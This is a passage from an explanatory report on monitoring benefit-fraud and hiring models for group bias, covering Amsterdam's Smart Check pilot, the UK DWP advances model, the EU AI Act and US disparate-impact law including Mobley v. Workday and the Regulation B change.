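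Each check also intrudes on somebody's life and may delay money they need. An agency can limit the intrusion by starting with data it already holds, as long as staff treat random and model-selected cases alike. Random selection does not improve the investigators' judgement, so if they demand more paperwork from one group, the random sample will contain the same label bias as the other records.

### A monitoring routine

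For each case, the agency should log the score, the model version, the cut-off and the inputs as they stood that day. It should also log the staff member's decision, the final outcome after any appeal, and the dates. The most important entry is whether the model, a staff member or a random draw selected the case, because without it nobody can later separate the random sample from the rest. The agency should keep group membership in a separate file that caseworkers cannot open.

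Selection rates are available immediately, so the agency can compare them every month. Outcomes take longer. If some investigations last three months, an early comparison will include only the quick ones, which may differ from the rest. The agency should wait until nearly all the cases from a period have closed before comparing outcomes. It should also make an extra comparison whenever it changes the model, the cut-off or the benefit rules.

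The number of cases also limits how often a comparison is useful. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between true rates *s*(A) and *s*(B) at the usual 5% significance level, the agency needs about this many people from each group:

*n* = 7.85 × [*s*(A) × (1 − *s*(A)) + *s*(B) × (1 − *s*(B))] ÷ (*s*(A) − *s*(B))²

| True rates in the two groups | People needed from each group |
|---|---|
| 20% and 30% | 290 |
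| 20% and 25% | 1,100 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 |
| 5% and 7% | 2,200 |
| 5% and 6% | 8,200 |

An agency that makes 200 random checks a month in each group would need about two months of data to detect the difference between fraud rates of 5% and 10%, but 11 months for 5% and 7%, and more than three years for 5% and 6%.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. Over a year of monthly tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46% even if the groups do not differ. Requiring *z* to be above 3 or below −3 reduces that chance to about 3%, but the agency will then miss more real gaps. It therefore makes sense to set a low threshold for looking into a gap and a higher one for stopping the model. The agency should fix both before launch, when nobody knows which result they will favour. It might adopt rules like these:

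| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Selection rates differ by more than the agreed amount, with *z* beyond ±2 | An analyst examines the cases within two weeks |
| The gap lasts three months, or *z* goes beyond ±3 | The agency suspends retraining and compares the groups in the random sample |
| Closed cases show that the model wrongly selects one group more often than the agreed limit allows | The agency stops using the model |
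| Model-selected cases contain no more fraud than random ones | The agency stops using the model |
| More than 5% of cases lack a log entry or an outcome | The agency stops using the model until it has repaired the log |

Somebody must have the authority to order a stop, and the agency must know what will replace the model. Both questions arose in Amsterdam.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In Amsterdam, caseworkers screen welfare applications and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing a model, Smart Check, to take over the screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of investigations.

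*Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025), an MIT Technology Review investigation republished by the Pulitzer Center, describes what happened. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* provides the detailed figures, which the city calculated for the journalists because data protection law prevented it from sharing individual records.

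The model was trained on about 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a judgement the city admitted was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases were positive, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice, so the training data did not represent applicants as a whole.

The model used 15 inputs, including past benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register, also lists information about income and housing. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxy features such as postcodes. They chose a type of model that lets staff see how each input affects the score. The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

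The city wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly. It therefore compared the number of people the model wrongly flagged with everyone in their group, including those who did need investigating. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged ÷ everyone (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
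| Wrongly flagged ÷ people who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged ÷ everyone flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows look worse for non-Dutch applicants, and the last looks worse for Dutch ones. The base rates differ, as they did in the COMPAS dispute. The figures imply that 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch applicants in these records deserved investigation. Rates that high are unlikely among ordinary applicants, and the gap may partly reflect whom caseworkers investigated in the past.

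### Reweighting the training data

Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often than men and non-Dutch applicants.

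The developers tried to correct the nationality bias by reweighting the training data. The usual formula for this method is

weight = (group's share of records × label's share of records) ÷ share of records with both

In an invented set of 100 records, 28 of 40 non-Western applicants and 30 of 60 Western applicants have the label, so 58% of all records have it. Each labelled non-Western record gets a weight of 0.40 × 0.58 ÷ 0.28 = 0.83, and each labelled Western record gets 1.16. Unlabelled records get 1.40 if non-Western and 0.84 if Western. After weighting, 58% of each group has the label, so signs of nationality are less useful for predicting it. The method removes the whole difference between the groups without checking whether any individual label is correct.

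On the old applications, reweighting nearly eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants in the share wrongly flagged. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting had widened two other gaps. Among people who needed no investigation, the model had already flagged full-time parents more often than others, and reweighting increased this difference. It also widened the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong.

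Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that correcting for nationality would not guarantee fair treatment of groups such as women with a migration background. The Participation Council, an advisory body that includes welfare recipients, had asked the city in March 2022 to abandon the project. It considered the model disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

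### The live pilot and the decision to stop

When the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023, the bias returned in the opposite direction. The pilot ran from April to July according to the register, but from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports.

| Who did the screening | More often wrongly flagged, by nationality | More often wrongly flagged, by sex |
|---|---|---|
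| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, old applications | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, old applications | Little difference | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women |

Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged in the pilot, but that could easily be chance. If half of the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged about a tenth of all applicants, the rates would be roughly 11% for women and 9% for men, and *z* would be only 1.3. The city would have needed about 3,500 people of each sex for an 80% chance of detecting such a gap. The pilot was therefore too small to show convincingly either that the model was biased against women or that it was fair to them.

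The evidence on effectiveness was also discouraging, because the model led to more investigations but about the same share proved justified as before. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off was too low, which is understandable given how many training cases were positive. The city could easily have raised the cut-off, but that would not have explained why the bias had reversed.

The pilot's design made it harder to compare the model with caseworkers. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model completely replaced their screening, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. Guo and colleagues report instead that a person also reviewed each application. Leaving a random half of the applications to caseworkers would have let the city compare the two under the same conditions.

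Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. The team wanted about another year to test and improve it, but Rutger Groot Wassink, who ran social affairs for the city, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later said continuing with a biased model would have been very difficult to justify. The city estimates it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for advice from the consultancy Deloitte.

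Screening went back to the caseworkers, whom the city's analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called the outcome "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias but has postponed it several times. An organisation that stops using a model should keep running the same group comparisons on whatever replaces it, and should correct its public records. Amsterdam updated the register entry in September 2025 to mark the model as out of use, but the entry still lists fairer treatment and better detection among the model's advantages.

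### The UK model for benefit advances

DWP, the UK benefits department, has kept its model for Universal Credit advances in use since May 2022, despite finding disparities. When the model rates a request as high risk, the department pauses payment until a caseworker has reviewed the request. As the National Audit Office explains, the department feeds the results of these reviews back into the model, which could create a feedback loop.

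As a partial safeguard, DWP sends caseworkers a random sample of low-risk requests alongside the high-risk ones, without telling them which is which. It reports that high-risk requests are 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent as those in a comparison sample, which it says combines high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". That cannot mean half of each, because the ratio could then not exceed 2, even if the low-risk half contained no fraud. DWP may have sampled the same fraction of each kind, or reweighted the results.

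The random referrals do not give the department a reliable figure for fraud in advances. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter to Parliament, the department's most senior official says the department has no formal programme of random checks to measure the share of fraudulent requests (Schofield, 2025). It infers from wider statistics that fraud accounted for £0–60 million of the £0.8 billion in advances in 2024–25. The model led staff to reject about 7,000 requests over three years, saving less than £5 million. The department cannot separate the model's cost from its other spending on data analysis, so nobody can say whether the model saves more than it costs.

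### What the fairness analysis found

The department's 2025 analysis compares how often the model refers each group to caseworkers and what share of those referrals end in a refusal. It counts a referral that ends in a refusal as correct. In each row below, a value of 1 would mean the two groups had the same rate.

| Group | Comparison group | Relative chance of referral | Relative chance that a referral was correct |
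|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Reported no illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

People aged 66 and over were 49 times as likely to be referred as the comparison group, but they made only 0.1% of requests. The result for those aged 55–65 is more reliable and more worrying. The model referred them 2.8 times as often as the comparison group, and a smaller share of their referrals was correct, so wrong referrals, as a share of all requests, must have been more than 2.8 times as common in this group.

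Non-UK nationals also faced wrong referrals at more than twice the rate of UK nationals. Referrals in the two groups were about equally likely to be correct. We would expect this if fraud were more common among requests from non-UK nationals and the model handled both groups equally well, or if caseworkers refused legitimate requests from non-UK nationals more readily. The analysis cannot distinguish these explanations. It also gives no results by group for the low-risk sample, which would show whose fraud the model misses.

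The department rates a result as "good" when both ratios point in the same direction, but a harmful pattern can meet that standard. It rated the result for couples as good, although they were only slightly less likely to be referred than single claimants and their referrals were correct only about a quarter as often. If more than about 21% of single claimants' referrals were correct, couples were more likely to be wrongly referred.

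DWP concluded that there was "minimal concern" about discrimination and that it was reasonable to keep using the model, but said it would retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality. It pointed out that a person makes every decision and that the median delay for wrongly referred requests was one day. The National Audit Office noted that the claimants affected also have to find and supply extra evidence. In its public record of the model, DWP says it retrains the model if performance falls significantly or a fairness assessment finds disparities. It gives no threshold for either and does not say what would make it stop using the model.

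### Outside reviews and criticism

In August 2026 the IMA, a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in the UK, accepted the department's safeguards. According to *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the watchdog visited the department, saw classified information and was satisfied that the model did not use nationality, "or similar", as a risk factor. It found no increased risk of disadvantage for the European citizens whose rights it protects.

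Outsiders cannot check the classified evidence. The published reasoning is also incomplete, because a model that doesn't use nationality can still treat nationalities differently through proxy features. The finding may still be right for the people it covers, because the department's ratio of 2.27 is for all non-UK nationals and the figure for Europeans alone could be lower.

The campaign group Big Brother Watch reached a very different conclusion. Its *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* describes the model as "riddled with algorithmic bias" and says that the department went to court to keep details of its data risks secret. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an internal analysis from February 2024 found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Because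 the model scores so many requests, even a small gap can be statistically significant. But age was the only protected trait in the 2025 analysis, so the public cannot see whether the gap for disabled people has changed.

The department argues that publishing more would help fraudsters avoid detection. That argument is stronger for withholding the inputs and the cut-off than for withholding each group's selection and error rates. In October 2026 an MP asked for referral and outcome rates by protected characteristic for the department's AI models. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records the reply, which gave no rates and said that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The department's model for advances refers requests to caseworkers for review, so the reply did not address those referrals, although the department's fairness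 analysis covers them.

The department may soon have a new model to monitor. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that the department was testing a model to choose existing Universal Credit claims for review, with staff still making all the decisions. The department already selects some of these reviews at random to look for new kinds of error. If it logs which reviews were selected at random and records claimants' protected groups, it can compare the new model with random selection from the start.

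## Which tests the law requires or permits

To monitor a model for harm, an organisation needs data on protected groups and a reason to act on the results. Laws in the European Union and the United States affect both, but few require a check on whether the model predicts the right thing.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Comparing groups | Choice of label |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers must look for bias, with no set method or pass mark | Providers must address what their data are supposed to measure |
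| EU AI Act, Article 4a | In force | Permits the use of sensitive data, under strict conditions | Not addressed |
| US employment law | In force, though federal agencies are retreating from it | A gap can support a lawsuit | A court can consider it once someone has shown a gap |
| US credit regulation | Changed on 21 July 2026; two lawsuits pending | A gap alone no longer breaks the rule | Matters only if the lender meant to discriminate |
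| New York City's hiring-audit law | In force | Requires impact ratios by sex and race | Not addressed |
| Colorado's disclosure law | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Replaces an act aimed at preventing discrimination | Not directly addressed |

### Article 10 and the label

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, includes CV-sorting software and credit scoring that can stop someone getting a loan among its examples. Article 10 governs the data that providers (the organisations that develop such systems) use to train and test them.

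The current text of the European Commission's *Article 10* requires providers to have suitable practices for handling their data, covering where the data came from, why they were originally collected and how they were labelled. The practices must also cover the provider's assumptions about what the data, including the labels, are "supposed to measure and represent". If Article 10 had applied to the health-care model that predicted costs, its developer would have had to address the assumption that cost represents a patient's need for care.

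Providers must also examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination or harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and take appropriate measures against any they find. The text emphasizes systems whose outputs influence their future inputs, as in the feedback loops in benefit investigations.

Article 10 doesn't name a fairness measure, set a maximum gap or require a reference measure. The developer of the health-care model could have compared predicted with actual costs for each racial group, found a close match and reported that it had looked for bias. The requirement that data be as free of errors as possible may not help, because a hospital bill can accurately record what a patient's care cost. A regulator would have a better argument under the requirement that data be relevant to the system's intended purpose, but the provider describes that purpose and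 can rewrite the description to fit the label.

Technical standards may eventually settle some of these questions. The *Data and data governance guideline*, a non-binding guide from Spain's AI regulator, AESIA, lists several relevant standards as still under development.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act may barely apply to some harmful models. For systems developed without training on data, it covers only the data used for testing. Staff at the Dutch student-grant agency wrote their scoring rules by hand, and the act's definition of AI may not cover such rules at all. The Dutch government's apology and compensation were based on the older ban on indirect discrimination, which applies however an organisation makes its decisions.

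### Later dates and older systems

The European Union's duties for high-risk AI systems were due to begin in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. The stated reasons were delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities.

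The high-risk duties will apply to systems already in use by those dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that a provider that has lawfully marketed even one unit of a model before the deadline can go on selling the same design without meeting the new requirements. A company could therefore launch a hiring model in November 2027 and never have to examine its label under Article 10, as long as it made no significant changes to the design.

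### Article 4a: permission to use sensitive data

EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health. Age and sex are not among them, so an auditor can usually study those traits under the ordinary rules. Article 4a creates an exception for the special categories when someone needs them to detect and correct bias.

An earlier version of the exception covered only providers of high-risk systems. The 2026 regulation extended it to organisations that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI, because bias can also arise from how an organisation uses a model. An employer might choose a cut-off that the developer never tested. The exception has applied since the regulation came into force in July 2026, so providers can test for bias well before testing becomes mandatory.

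The data must be strictly necessary for the purpose. The European Commission had proposed a looser test. National Law Review reports that in January 2026 the EU's data protection bodies recommended keeping the strict one, and Cuatrecasas reports that the Council and Parliament then restored it.

| Condition | Likely effect on an audit |
|---|---|
| Other data, including anonymised or synthetic data, would not be effective | If a statistics office can supply group totals, as in the Dutch student-grant case, the auditor may not be allowed to use individual records |
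| The organisation limits reuse, secures the data and replaces names with codes | Staff cannot freely use the data for other projects |
| No other party receives or gains access to the data | Outside auditors may have to rely on figures that the organisation calculates |
| The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends | Monitoring for a bias that returns may mean collecting the data again |
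| Records explain why the data were strictly necessary | The organisation has to justify its choice of method |

These safeguards protect people from misuse of very private information, but they also make independent checks harder. DLA Piper, another law firm, expects in its guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that the exception will give companies a clearer way to test models for recruitment, credit and health-care triage. Article 4a does not require anyone to run such tests or specify which label to test. It could help with some reference measures that are themselves sensitive health data, such as blood tests.

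### Disparate impact in American law

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification, whether or not anyone intended the harm.

The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. The company required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for its better jobs. These requirements served as proxies for ability to do the work, but the company had not shown that they measured it, and they excluded Black workers at a higher rate.

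A disparate-impact case has up to three steps. The person suing must first show that a practice causes a substantial gap between groups. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary to the business. If that defense succeeds, the person suing can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative that does less harm.

The label can come up at the second or third step. An employer might have to explain why a supervisor's ratings are a fair measure of performance, or why it did not train the model on a better measure. But a court might accept the model's accuracy as proof that it is job-related. Barocas and Selbst warned in their 2016 article that a model predicting a plausible-looking target may pass the legal test even if the records behind that target are biased.

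The 1978 federal guidelines contain the four-fifths rule and an instruction that employers check measures of job performance for anything that would unfairly alter one group's scores. This is in effect a check for label bias. The EEOC plans to rescind its part of the guidelines, which would remove the instruction from its rules.

A presidential order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to abandon disparate impact as far as possible. But an order cannot repeal a statute, and Congress wrote the rules for proving disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so employees and applicants can still sue. The loss of federal enforcement may matter less for AI than it seems, because the EEOC had brought no case of its own over an employer's use of AI even before the order, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

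### Mobley v. Workday

In the most closely watched private case, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applicants, in 2023. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reports that Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, blamed the software for 80 to 100 rejections. Workday denies discriminating.

Employment law mainly regulates employers, so Mobley first had to show that the law could apply to a software company. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, but found it plausible that Workday acted as the employers' agent because they had delegated part of rejecting and advancing candidates to it. If that theory succeeds at trial, suppliers of decision models could be liable for gaps between groups that their customers never measured.

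The age claim could become very large because the court has provisionally let it proceed on behalf of a group, which AI Law Wiki's *Mobley v Workday Inc* describes as applicants over 40 rejected through the platform since 24 September 2020. This ruling let the court notify possible members, who must choose to join. It did not decide whether Workday discriminated.

Workday has also argued that job applicants cannot bring a disparate-impact claim under the age law. Two federal appeals courts in other regions have held that this part of the law protects only existing employees. The trial judge, Rita Lin, disagreed and in July 2026 refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A later appeal could still end the age claim.

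In June, Lin allowed claims under California law to continue, along with a claim about "proxy indicators". The proxy claim alleges that the software filters out people with gaps in their employment history, which could disadvantage applicants who have been ill or disabled. Lin dismissed an attempt to add a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans, on procedural grounds. By late August, the court had ruled on what evidence the parties must exchange, according to CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026).

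These rulings concern what the applicants may try to prove. They do not establish how Workday's models work, whether they caused a gap or what they predict. Evidence exchanged in the case could resolve those questions, although much of it may stay confidential.

### The credit rule that changed in July 2026

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending. For almost fifty years its main regulation, Regulation B, recognised disparate impact, calling it the "effects test". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test, effective 21 July 2026.

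In an invented example, a lender trains a model to predict whether a borrower will ever pay more than 30 days late. The model accepts 60% of group A and 42% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.70. If the model instead predicted the money lost on each loan, it would accept 60% of group A and 51% of group B, a ratio of 0.85, with the same total losses. Under the old regulation, a rejected applicant could argue that predicting losses met the lender's needs with less harm. Under the new one, the lender can keep predicting late payment unless it chose that target to disadvantage group B.

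*CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, a National Consumer Law Center guide for consumers' lawyers, quotes the regulation's new official wording. Neutral criteria remain unlawful if they act as proxies for a protected trait and someone designed or applied them intending to favour or harm people with that trait. Label bias usually arises without that intention, so the rule will seldom cover it.

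Finding a gap is difficult too. Some commenters on the proposal asked the CFPB to clarify whether lenders could still lawfully estimate applicants' race to check their own compliance. In May 2026 the bureau also dropped prices, reasons for denial and detailed racial categories from the data it will collect on small-business loans (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). Outsiders will therefore have less information for detecting gaps in that market.

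Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations filed the first in Washington in May. Two of these plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, are firms that stand to lose business if lenders stop testing their models for disparate impact. The plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027, according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). The National Urban League and an association of community developers filed the second lawsuit in Massachusetts on 29 October, according to Rouzer (2026), *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

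Lenders can still be liable for disparate impact under some laws. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which applies to mortgages and home-improvement loans, covers disparate impact. For car loans, credit cards and other personal credit, liability depends on the state. NCLC names California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among those with strong laws, and New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that disparate impact may still be unlawful there. A national lender may therefore have good reason to keep testing for it.

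### Arguments for and against the retreat

The legal dispute is mainly about wording. In its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB points out that the Supreme Court has looked for language about an action's effects before allowing disparate-impact claims under other statutes. The bureau finds no such language in the credit act, which bans discrimination "on the basis of" certain traits.

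NCLC replies that the employment law in *Griggs* used the same phrase. Congress also had that case in mind when it expanded the credit act in 1976, since a Senate report said courts could consider the effects of a lender's practices. The CFPB acknowledges this history but gives more weight to the text. The Supreme Court has never decided the question for credit. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the dispute to reach the Court and says the conservative majority may well agree with the bureau.

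The bureau also fears that lenders who worry about disparate impact will consider race or sex when they design their policies, which the act is meant to prevent. Lenders might also avoid cheaper or more innovative methods because they cannot predict the effect on each group. An industry commenter added that lenders already have every incentive to lend to anyone creditworthy.

The first concern has some force, because a developer who searches for the model with the smallest gap is using group membership to choose a model, even if group membership is not an input to the model. But a lender can measure a gap without committing to any particular response. The argument about incentives is weaker when the label is the problem, because a lender can profit from creditworthy applicants only if it can recognise them, and it never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

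Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. Many opponents argued that disparate impact becomes more important as lenders adopt complex AI. A lender may not know why its model disadvantages a group, and an applicant is even less likely to find evidence of intent. Rouzer notes that mortgage lenders deny applicants of colour more often than White applicants even after allowing for credit score, income and loan size. This gap alone does not identify the cause.

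### Colorado's change of approach

Colorado's 2024 AI Act came closer to the European approach than any other American law discussed here. It required developers of high-risk systems and organisations using them to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable algorithmic discrimination, including unlawful disparate impact. Those organisations had to regularly assess the risks the systems posed. Developers had to document how they had checked their data sources for suitability and possible bias, which could have prompted questions about the label.

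Legislators postponed the act, then repealed it and replaced it with a disclosure law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Disclosure can help a person challenge a mistake in their own case, such as a debt that belongs to someone else. It helps less against label bias, because a rejected applicant cannot calculate selection rates or compare the label with a reference measure. Existing discrimination laws still apply, but someone has to find the gap before those laws can be used.

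### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a group-level test. An employer that uses certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor examine each tool within the year before its use. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city.

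The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other laws may make that risky. The audit does not cover age or disability, two of the traits at issue in the Workday case. It also does not examine what the tool predicts or whether that relates to job performance.

Even the required ratio can miss a large gap. If a tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 from each group score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 80 of them are men, the selection rate is 2% for women and 8% for men, a ratio of 0.25 that would not appear in the published audit.

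The audits can also hide gaps in individual jobs, because the city's guidance appears to call for pooling data across jobs and employers. The researchers who studied pymetrics criticised this practice. An employer can ask its auditor for separate results for each job, and for ratios at the cut-off it actually uses, without waiting for the city to change its rules.
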